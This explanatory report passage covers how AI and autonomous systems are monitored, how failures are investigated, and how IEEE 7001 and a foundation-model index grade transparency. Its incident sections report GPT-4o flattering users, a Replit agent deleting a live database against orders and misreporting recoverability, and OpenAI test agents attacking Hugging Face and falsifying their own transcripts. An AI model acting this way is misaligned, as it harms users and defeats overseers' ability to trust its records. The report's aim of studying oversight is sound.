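They sort monitoring into six categories. *Functionality* monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and *operational* monitoring checks whether the service stays up. The other four categories are *human factors* (how people interact with the system), *security* (attacks and misuse), *compliance* (laws and rules) and *large-scale impacts* (wider effects on people). Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, while security came up more in the papers.

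Participants wanted trusted standards and asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Correct answers to check a system's output against are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered. For example, the shop's chat records, payments and model calls might sit with three different suppliers. Monitoring costs money, especially when people do the checking, and participants worried about finding qualified staff.

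Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. The log an investigator uses to reconstruct a wrongful refund also contains the customer's purchases and complaints. Removing the customer's name may not be enough to protect their privacy, because the times and details of their activity can still identify them.

Rao and colleagues collected expert opinions and did not measure any systems. Their report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how many companies lack usable logs or whether companies that monitor more have fewer failures. Surveys of practice don't yet fill this gap. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how they monitored running systems, among many other questions, but the 129 responses date from 2019, before the current generation of language models. The team is repeating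 the survey.

### How often to test

One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, along with whether dates or events should trigger monitoring.

Testing on *fixed dates* is the simplest option, and the best interval depends on what a delay costs. Suppose the shop pays $4 to check each refund, so a test of 250 refunds costs $1,000. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the system gets about 16 more refunds wrong each day. If each loses $60, the shop loses about $1,000 a day until it notices. If one such fall happens each year at an unpredictable time, it goes unnoticed, on average, for half the interval between tests.

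| Interval | Yearly cost of tests | Expected loss before detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | $4,000 | $46,000 | $50,000 |
| Monthly | $12,000 | $15,000 | $27,000 |
| Weekly | $52,000 | $3,500 | $55,500 |
| Daily | $365,000 | $500 | $365,500 |

The total is lowest when the interval in days is

*T* = √(730 *C* / (*k* *L*)),

where *C* is the cost of a test, *k* the number of falls per year and *L* the loss per day. For the shop, *T* is 27 days. With four falls a year it would be about 14 days. An automatic rerun of 250 saved cases might cost only $30 in model fees, which makes an interval of about five days worthwhile. The calculation assumes that every test catches the fall, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms. A hospital would have to put a value on harm to patients, which would justify much more frequent tests.

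With *event triggers*, such as the regression run after each update, the shop can test as soon as it knows about a change instead of waiting for the next fixed date. Events outside the system, such as a holiday sale or a jump in the PSI, can also trigger tests. The shop still needs the fixed dates to catch unannounced changes.

*Continuous checks* add up evidence case by case. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for clinical AI, cites researchers who used one such method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. For the shop, it would keep a running score:

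*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ),

where *w*ₜ is ln(0.15/0.10), or about +0.41, if refund *t* was wrong, and ln(0.85/0.90), or about −0.06, if it was right. About seven correct refunds cancel out one error. While the agent is right 90% of the time, the score keeps falling back towards 0, but at 85% it tends to climb. With an alarm at a score of 4 and ten randomly chosen refunds checked each day, the shop would have less than one false alarm a year on average. It would notice a fall to 85% after roughly four weeks, which is no faster than the monthly test, but it would notice a collapse to 50% within a few days.

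Some errors need to be caught before they show up in statistics. For agents that act, Pan and colleagues recommend passing every tool call through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't alter. Fixed rules block clearly forbidden actions, while a separate monitor looks for sequences of steps that are ordinary individually but together don't fit the task. As the risk rises, the response goes from extra logging to a pause for human approval to isolating the system.

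Testers can't measure a system's accuracy until they know the correct answers. Confirmed diagnoses for Kopanitsa's System C took two to eight weeks to arrive, so a daily accuracy test would have measured its performance on patients seen weeks earlier. Missing and late inputs are visible at the moment of prediction, and in Kopanitsa's data they changed before calibration did or at about the same time. A hospital in that position can check its data feeds every day and its accuracy whenever enough outcomes have come in.

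## What incident reports show about missed faults and missing records

Companies mostly keep their monitoring data private, but some publish an account after a serious failure. A good account lets outsiders work out which test would have caught the fault and whether the company had the records to find the cause.

### Faults too small for the average to show

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error much more frequent. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Meanwhile, a misconfiguration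 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change at about the same time exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The bug sometimes made some models drop the most likely next word.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Pooling results from all servers also helps to explain it. If misrouted requests succeeded 70% of the time instead of 90%, and 0.8% of traffic went to the wrong servers, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points. By the sample-size formula for the shop's monthly check, testers would need about 218,000 cases to detect that drop reliably, and about 600 even in the worst hour. If they had tested each group of servers separately, about 20 cases per group would have been enough.

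Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which is easy to run because a program can detect Thai in an English reply without a correct answer to compare it with.

Access to records was a bigger problem. Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the failures they were trying to explain. The compiler bug also appeared and disappeared with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so it is unclear whether that model had the bug.

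A shop whose refund agent ran on Sonnet 4 would have known even less, because its log might have shown bad refunds but normally not which of the provider's servers had answered. The bad refunds would also have clustered, since a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there.

### A fault that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

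OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that no release test measured flattery, although the company's own rules for its models discourage it. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

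The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, since an agent that approved every refund would score very well. A direct test would be to ask the model each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match.

OpenAI knew which changes it had made, but it couldn't be sure from that alone what had caused the problem. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to cause it. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. To confirm this, engineers would have to retrain the model without each change in turn, and OpenAI describes no such experiment. Outsiders had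 less information, because the company hadn't announced the update in advance and its release notes gave little detail.

### Records that outsiders did not get

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers could reconstruct the cause from the car's data. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after one. A simulated crash that left a person under the car would have tested this decision.

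Cruise had the records, but its first written reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), left out the dragging. According to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, staff tried to show officials the video over a poor internet connection and didn't mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

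Less public information is available about a failure in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. The account comes mainly from posts on X by the customer, Jason Lemkin, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Testers could have looked for this fault by giving the agent a copy of a database and telling it not to change anything. Replit's fix separates development databases from live ones, so it works even if the agent ignores the order.

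### What investigators had after the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test left far more records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble before the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI had already investigated internally but learned that its models were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face.

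OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable check but wasn't applying it to its internal tests.

OpenAI invited two staff members of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days on site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. From this, they could identify the models, reconstruct the order of events and establish that about 700 agents took part.

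The records still had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' messaging activity. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

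More than 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out others. Readers of an ordinary log assume that the system it describes isn't trying to mislead them, and here that assumption was wrong.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the attackers ran the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents were deceptive.

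METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

### A flight recorder for robots and AI

Investigators can do little if a system never made the right records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which an elderly woman collapses at home and her care robot wanders about without calling for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot failed to call, and the manufacturer might not know either.

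*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it, and another gives the number and dates of the records. The others can hold what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, the positions the motors actually reached, and its decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

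A recorder has limited storage, so new entries overwrite the oldest. If the care robot's recorder has room for 100,000 entries and writes ten a second, it holds less than three hours of data. If the robot is still wandering when a neighbour calls that evening, the entries from the moment of the fall are gone. Aircraft recorders keep at least 25 hours. Car recorders have traditionally saved only the few seconds before a crash, which is enough to investigate a collision but too short to investigate why a robot failed to call for help.

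The draft also assumes that the robot sends true data, since the one-way flow doesn't stop it from sending false data. Each entry carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so that investigators can detect damage. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so someone who altered an entry could calculate a new checksum to match.

The draft makes every field about what the robot sensed, did or decided optional, including the reason for a decision. Reasons are harder to log than actions because an action already exists as a command that the recorder can copy. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield shows an entry in which the code 2 and the number 40 mean *turn left 40 degrees*. He adds the label *avoid obstacle right* to give the reason. A programmer can supply that label if a rule in the program tells the robot to turn left when something is on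 its right.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would show an investigator exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules, but a neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers, and nobody can simply read a reason off them. Even for ordinary robots, the draft of IEEE 7001 required reasons only at the fourth of its five levels for accident investigators, and Winfield and colleagues note that this requires access to parts of the control system that are not normally available.

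Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, and METR's transcripts included this text. It is useful evidence, but experiments have shown that it can leave out things that influenced the answer. An explanation that an agent writes afterwards is weaker evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but Lemkin could not learn from this what had caused the deletion. The shop using the refund agent can get better evidence by logging the information the agent was given, such as the policy page and the result of the eligibility check. An investigator can then rerun the case with one of these changed and see whether the decision changes.

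A fuller record also exposes more of people's private lives. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, expect a care robot's recorder to need video, voice recordings and data from sensors around the home. They planned to test this by staging an accident, with an actor playing an injured woman and outside investigators given one day to find the cause from the recorder and written witness statements.

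### What published cases cannot show

These cases include only faults that a company noticed, found out something about and decided to publish, so they are not a representative sample of AI failures. Suppose one company has 40 failures and publishes half of them, while another has 100 and publishes 5%. The public sees 20 failures at the first and five at the second, and will probably trust the second more, even though it had more failures.

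Public databases collect more cases, but each has its own idea of what counts:

- The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and covers alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part.
- The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds events automatically in news reports. It separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could.
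- The AIAAIC Repository also includes controversies, so a disputed system can appear without a specific accident.
- NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

The Cruise crash fits all four. Anthropic's faulty servers may not fit any of them, since no one has identified a particular injury or loss, and a thousand wrongly refused refunds might never reach a newspaper. The problem is older than AI agents. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, in one US government list going back to 1984, while another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The researchers knew that a security robot had bruised a child in a shopping mall only because the national press had reported it.

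Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how much a system was used. One study of surgical robots found 144 deaths in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, over a period with more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported death per 12,000 procedures, although some deaths may not have been reported and the robot may not have caused those that were. No comparable figure exists for AI agents, because companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempt. Even NHTSA, which can compel reports, warns that its crash counts do not account for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive.

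Other industries learn much of what they know from minor events. The English health service receives over two million safety reports a year, and only about 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect in a major accident inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish staff or support lawsuits. An AI company that publishes a post-mortem generally has no such protection. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions in drafting and editing its report, though it stands by the findings.

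## How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

Engineers could reconstruct the Cruise crash because the robotaxi had kept its data. The company that builds an autonomous system mostly decides whether the system keeps such data and who may see it. IEEE 7001-2021 lists the records and explanations that a system can provide to each audience, roughly in order of difficulty, so that an assessor can check which ones exist.

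According to IEEE (2022), the project began in December 2016, the standards board approved the text in December 2021, and IEEE published it in March 2022. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey that found calls for transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines, but they complain that each set has its own vague definition, which gives an engineer nothing to test.

Their paper describes the June 2020 draft, and IEEE reworded parts of it before publication. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes an August 2021 draft and reports that the published text does not differ significantly on the points the paper uses, including the definitions and the levels for users.

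### What counts as transparency

The information about causes that makes a system transparent can come from the system or its designers, so a manual or development record counts even if the system doesn't explain its own behavior.

The 2020 draft required the information to be "honest". The later draft changed this to "truthful" and warns against statements that are technically true but framed to mislead. Suppose the refund agent turns down a customer because a fraud check has flagged her account, but tells her that the shop accepts returns only within 30 days. This is true, but it was not the reason for the decision, so it is not transparency in this sense.

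Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. A technician's log may make a system transparent to investigators without making it explainable to anyone else.

IEEE 7001 covers a wide range of systems, including care robots, automated vehicles, medical diagnosis systems and chatbots. For systems that learn, it also covers their training data. It excludes the transparency of one system to another. If the refund agent negotiates with a courier's agent, the standard sets no requirements for the information they exchange, though it does cover how the parts of the shop's own system interact.

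### Five audiences

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had proposed four groups in 2017, with accident investigators counted among the regulators. IEEE 7001 has five. Two consist mainly of non-experts:

- users, who need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why;
- the general public and bystanders, who may share a pavement or a hospital corridor with it.

The other three are experts:

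- safety certifiers, who examine the system before it goes into service;
- incident and accident investigators, who examine it after something has gone wrong;
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who have to interpret the investigators' findings in court or in an insurance dispute.

These groups benefit from the standard, but applying it is normally the job of the people who specify, design, build, operate and maintain the system.

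A system gets a separate grade for each group, and a high grade for one implies nothing about the others.

### Six levels and a yes-or-no test

Winfield and colleagues admit that measuring transparency seemed impossible at first, because it isn't a physical quantity like energy use. They approached the problem by considering what each group can do. An accident investigator, for example, may have anything from no information about the cause to a very detailed timeline, and particular system features, such as a recorder, make the cause easier to find. The standard therefore defines each level of transparency by a feature that an assessor can find present or absent.

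The scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that seems achievable. The working group chose five steps as a compromise, because more would have been hard to tell apart and fewer would have been too coarse. Level 1 is what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. Levels 2 and above go beyond normal practice because the group wanted to challenge designers.

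For users, the two drafts define the levels as follows.

| Level | June 2020 draft, abbreviated and for robots only | August 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Barely any transparency, or none |
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information on how the system works, with scenarios |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
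| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if …?" | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

The main difference is at level 5, which the working group had left empty for users in 2020. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article on the published standard, gives five levels for every group, including users. The drafts also differ on which levels are feasible. Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, while the 2021 draft describes all levels as technically feasible.

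The levels for accident investigators, again abbreviated and for robots, come from the 2020 draft, so the final wording may differ.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | As level 2, but the log follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
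| 4 | As level 3, and the log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, and the designers give investigators tools to visualise the log |

Level 2 is not technically challenging. Level 3 was harder to reach than it looks, because in 2021 robots had no general logging standard, although at least one was in draft. Cars had a standard for event recorders, but it was closed.

The investigator levels are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3. This suits a log, because a recorded reason is of little use unless the log also shows what the robot did and when. The user levels in the 2020 draft are not cumulative. A robot can explain why it stopped without having a printed manual, and a designer may offer the level 2 simulation instead of the level 1 manual, or both. A single number is therefore ambiguous for users, since "level 3" could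 describe a robot with a manual, a simulation and a *why* button, or one with only the button. An assessment avoids this by listing every level the system meets.

Winfield and colleagues don't give full tables for the other three groups, but their examples show what many of the levels involve. At level 1 for the public, the system identifies itself as a machine, and people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else. The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed this idea and named it after the red flag that someone once had to carry in front of a motor car. Later levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. Certifiers get a technical specification and evidence of testing at the lowest level, then a fuller account of the system and its validation, then a simulation of it. For lawyers, the levels begin with a certified quality management system, followed by an ethical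 risk assessment and then processes of ethical governance. Level 4 adds complete audit trails for all three.

### Grading a toy and specifying a vacuum cleaner

An assessor can apply the levels to an existing system in a System Transparency Assessment. A designer can use them to set requirements for a system not yet built, in a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each process with a fictional product.

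RoboTED is a robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot that talks to children. nextVac, an established maker of household robot vacuum cleaners, wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes.

| Group | RoboTED: levels it meets | nextVac: levels it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Investigators | 2 | 3 |
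| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The bear reaches level 1 for users because its manual warns parents about risks such as addiction and shows them how to guard against hacking. An interactive online guide for parents and children raises this to level 2. For the public, the bear announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes. It gets level 2 for certifiers because it has passed the European safety standard for electric toys and its maker can show how it validated the design. A data log gives it level 2 for investigators, and an ethical risk assessment gives it level 2 for lawyers.

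The entry for lawyers doesn't mention a quality certificate, which is the level 1 requirement for the vacuum cleaner. If the levels for lawyers are cumulative, a strict assessor would have to ask for the certificate before awarding level 2.

nextVac starts by visiting hospitals and talking to staff, managers and cleaning contractors. Its specification then gives a reason for each level. Staff need a manual and an online guide, but not a robot that answers questions, because the machine will have only a few behaviours and will signal them with lights and sounds. The public must be able to see where its sensors are and read what data it stores. Investigators need a log of high-level decisions that contains no personal data, but not the reasons for those decisions, since the robot will have few behaviours and will not learn. Lawyers get level 4 mostly because the company already has the paperwork.

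The specification is useful partly because it requires the company to justify what it leaves out. But the level it sets for investigators also requires a log that follows an existing standard, and there was not yet such a standard for robots in general. A company that followed the specification literally would have had to wait for a standard or help write one.

### Compliance, and choosing the right level

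A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches at least level 1 for at least one group. It gets one of six grades for each of the five groups, so there are 7,776 (6⁵) possible combinations, and only the one with five zeros fails. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from an advertisement that just calls a product compliant with IEEE 7001. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement misleading and want companies to report the full assessment, group by group.

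The standard also falls well short of some early hopes for it. Robohub's *the infrastructure of life part 2 transparency*, a post from the start of the project, argued that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like a flight recorder. Under IEEE 7001, a robot without a recorder scores 0 for investigators but can still comply by having a user manual.

The standard doesn't specify which level a given product needs. Winfield and colleagues leave that to an ethical risk assessment, for which the British guide BS 8611 sets out a method. The assessor lists ways the product could harm people, including harms that an electrical safety test would miss, and recommends changes to reduce them. For RoboTED, the list includes tripping over the bear, overheating batteries, a child's belief that the bear cares about them, parents who trust it too much, weak security, and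 the lack of any log to investigate an accident. Because of the missing log, the assessment recommended fitting a recorder, and the bear's level 2 for investigators assumes that the maker has done so.

nextVac would repeat this process. It drafts the transparency specification, writes a product design from it, assesses the ethical risks of that design, and revises both until the result is feasible and deals with the risks. In general, a system that could injure someone will need higher levels than one that recommends music. But two careful assessors could still disagree over whether a particular risk calls for level 2 or level 4, because the standard has no table that converts one into the other.

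### Grading the refund agent

The grades below are an illustration, not a published assessment. They are based on the abbreviated levels and a hypothetical shop that has a help page about refunds, a dated log, a written procedure for the agent and saved test results, but no quality certificate or ethical risk assessment.

| Group | Level | Evidence | Obstacle to a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
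| Users | 1 | The help page explains how the agent decides, with examples | Nobody has checked the agent's own explanations |
| General public | 1 | The agent introduces itself as an automated system | The site doesn't say which chat data the shop keeps |
| Certifiers | 1 | The written procedure and dated test results | The shop can't describe how the provider trained and checked the model |
| Investigators | 2 | The log shows messages, lookups and payments with times | The log uses the shop's own format |
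| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 0 | None | No quality certificate |

The grade for users is the hardest to settle. If a customer types *why did you refuse my refund?*, the agent will answer fluently, and it will also say what it would do if she had lost her receipt. These abilities correspond to levels 3 and 4, which seemed to require new technology in 2021. A language model appears to provide both without extra programming, so a test that only checks whether they are present is now easy to pass.

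The requirement that the information be truthful is harder to check. For level 3, the shop could compare the agent's explanations with the log. An explanation is false if it cites the age of the order when the eligibility tool had reported a final-sale item. For level 4, testers could ask the agent what it would do in 100 hypothetical cases, then submit each one as a real request to a copy of the system. If the agent does what it predicted in 85 cases, some of the other 15 may be ordinary inconsistency. The short definitions of the levels set no minimum accuracy, so one assessor could accept 85% and another could reject it.

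The shop could avoid much of this difficulty by having a few lines of ordinary code write the explanation instead of the model. The code would take the result of the eligibility check and tell the customer, *Your order is 41 days old and our limit is 30*. The claim to level 3 would then be about as reliable as the log, provided the agent always acts on the result of the check.

The shop might also save the model's written reasoning, which looks like the reasons that level 4 requires for investigators. But the levels are cumulative, so the grade stays at 2 until the log follows a recognised standard, even though an investigator would probably learn more from a log with reasons in an unusual format than from a standard log without them. Written reasoning can also be incomplete, so the shop should be slow to claim level 4 even after it has fixed the format.

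An ethical risk assessment would probably set higher targets for some groups. There is a strong argument for level 3 for users, because a customer who has been wrongly refused can't contest the decision without knowing the reason. The running commentary required at level 5 would probably annoy more people than it helped in a two-minute chat.

### What the drafters found difficult

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their standard. The field was young, and they found it hard to judge what they could reasonably require at the time, let alone over the standard's lifetime.

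Neural networks were the hardest case, because the drafters were unsure whether to call a system transparent if engineers can inspect all of it but not understand its behaviour. Certifying such systems is also difficult, because methods for verifying systems that learn are still being researched. Winfield and colleagues argue that grading them is still worthwhile, because an honest low grade exposes the gap in transparency. That seems right for a buyer who can choose a simpler system, such as a shop that could replace the agent with a fixed set of rules.

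The drafters also disagreed over whether a bare log is enough or whether people need an explanation. An explanation is an interpretation, and the system that produces it can introduce errors or bias. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* argues that any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system must be partly inaccurate or simply a lie. Taken literally, this would mean a large neural network could not meet level 3, which requires truthful information. But an explanation can omit a great deal without being false. For example, "the order was too old" does not describe the network, but the shop can test it by rerunning the case with a recent date.

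They also sometimes found it hard to foresee what a group would want the information for, and so what to require. Choosing its form was hard too. Written text is usual, but a diagram may be clearer, and people near a malfunctioning robot need an alarm.

Transparency can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. Explanations may also reveal private information, for example if the teddy bear explains its behaviour by repeating something the child told it. To address privacy and security problems, the drafters tie each assessment closely to existing information security standards. In the standard's medical example, one check confirms that patient data are encrypted and that only listed providers can see them, so an outsider can learn how a hospital protects its records without seeing the records.

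A shop might refuse to tell customers which signals trigger its fraud check, because secrecy is often the first defence against attackers. That reason is fair, though Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' tests of published defences suggest that secrecy adds only modest protection. The shop could give investigators the exact signals and tell the customer only that a fraud check delayed her refund and how to appeal. IEEE 7001 grades transparency separately for each group, so its grades show this kind of compromise.

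### Use since publication

Schor and colleagues conducted the most informative test of the standard so far, although they didn't grade any products. Between September and December 2021, they surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one scenario from the standard's appendices, either a credit-scoring system or a video site that moderates content, and one of the three transparency levels that the standard recommends for users in both scenarios.

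Four interviewees found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. Interviewees were more critical of the credit scenario. Designers objected that a rejected applicant needs to know what to do next, and that information without a remedy mainly frustrates people. This objection applies to the definition as much as to the levels, because a system can fully explain why it made a decision without telling anyone how to contest it. One engineer pointed out that a malicious developer with several true reasons for a refusal could give the most offensive one and still meet the requirement.

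The same engineer, who had 30 years of experience, tried to apply the yes-or-no test to level 1. He could not say whether a system provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were, whether any had disabilities and what they needed to know. This is a serious problem for a standard that depends on yes-or-no answers. However, he was judging a one-line definition, and the full standard also sets out how to demonstrate each feature.

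The survey also suggests that a higher level isn't always harder to provide, so a company can't treat the level number as a measure of effort. The 2021 draft describes each level as typically more challenging than the one before, but 50% of respondents called level 2 difficult to provide, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. Level 1 was the easiest and level 5 by far the hardest, at 81%. The interactive training material at level 2 takes time to build and update, while a short explanation at level 3 may need only a sentence on the screen.

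The sample was small, mostly European, and recruited largely through the lead researcher's networks. Few of the interviewees were native English speakers, and the survey took place before the standard came out. Schor and colleagues stress that they were studying designers' views, not assessing IEEE 7001. Even so, 18 of the 22 interviewees used no standards when they designed what users see, which suggests that the wording of the levels may not be the main obstacle.

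*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) offers evidence that the top user levels are still far off. It reviews systems that explain their own behaviour and uses a different scale, from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system notices that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 3, it also tailors the explanation to different audiences. No approach that researchers have built gets beyond level 2, and only one proposal reaches level 4. The two scales don't match step for step, but level 5 for users in IEEE 7001 also requires explanations that adapt to the person. A chatbot can easily adapt its wording, but that isn't evidence that its explanations are true.

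Some research draws on the standard. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) aligns its definition of transparency with that of IEEE 7001, and applies it both to the decisions people make about a system and to what happens inside the machine. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe the two processes in a review of standards. They also argue that systems whose functions change in use need certification that continues while they run. That would apply to the refund agent, because its provider could update the model the day after an assessment and make its explanations less accurate without changing the help page or the log. In July 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026; a scheme for AI audits) and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) both listed the standard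 in their references.

Citations are weak evidence that a standard is being used. Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether it is applied to real systems and whether versions are developed for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published IEEE 7001 grade for a real product. Companies may have graded products privately, and they would not want to advertise low grades. IEEE certifies the ethics of AI systems, including their transparency, through a separate programme.

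IEEE still lists the standard as active and offers the text free of charge, so cost doesn't explain the lack of published grades. The working group that wrote it has no current projects. IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years, which for this one would be around the end of 2031.

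## Scoring disclosures and testing what people understand

Nobody appears to have published an IEEE 7001 grade for a real product, but researchers have scored AI companies on a different transparency scale since 2023. Others have run experiments on whether people make better decisions when they get an explanation. Both kinds of study are relevant to the case for grading transparency, because a company can publish a lot without helping its readers.

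### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other companies build products on, such as the one behind the refund agent. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a score for how much developers disclose about their flagship foundation model and about how they build and release it. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere run the index.

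It has 100 indicators, each a question that a scorer can answer with yes or no. In the 2025 version, 34 indicators concern what went into building the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. One asks whether the developer states how much energy the final training run used. Another asks whether it has published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which the shop would like to know before it rents the model. A developer's score is

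*S* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the developer discloses enough on indicator *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers for a report covering all the indicators. Seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled the report itself from public documents. Two people then scored every answer separately, agreed on 89% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

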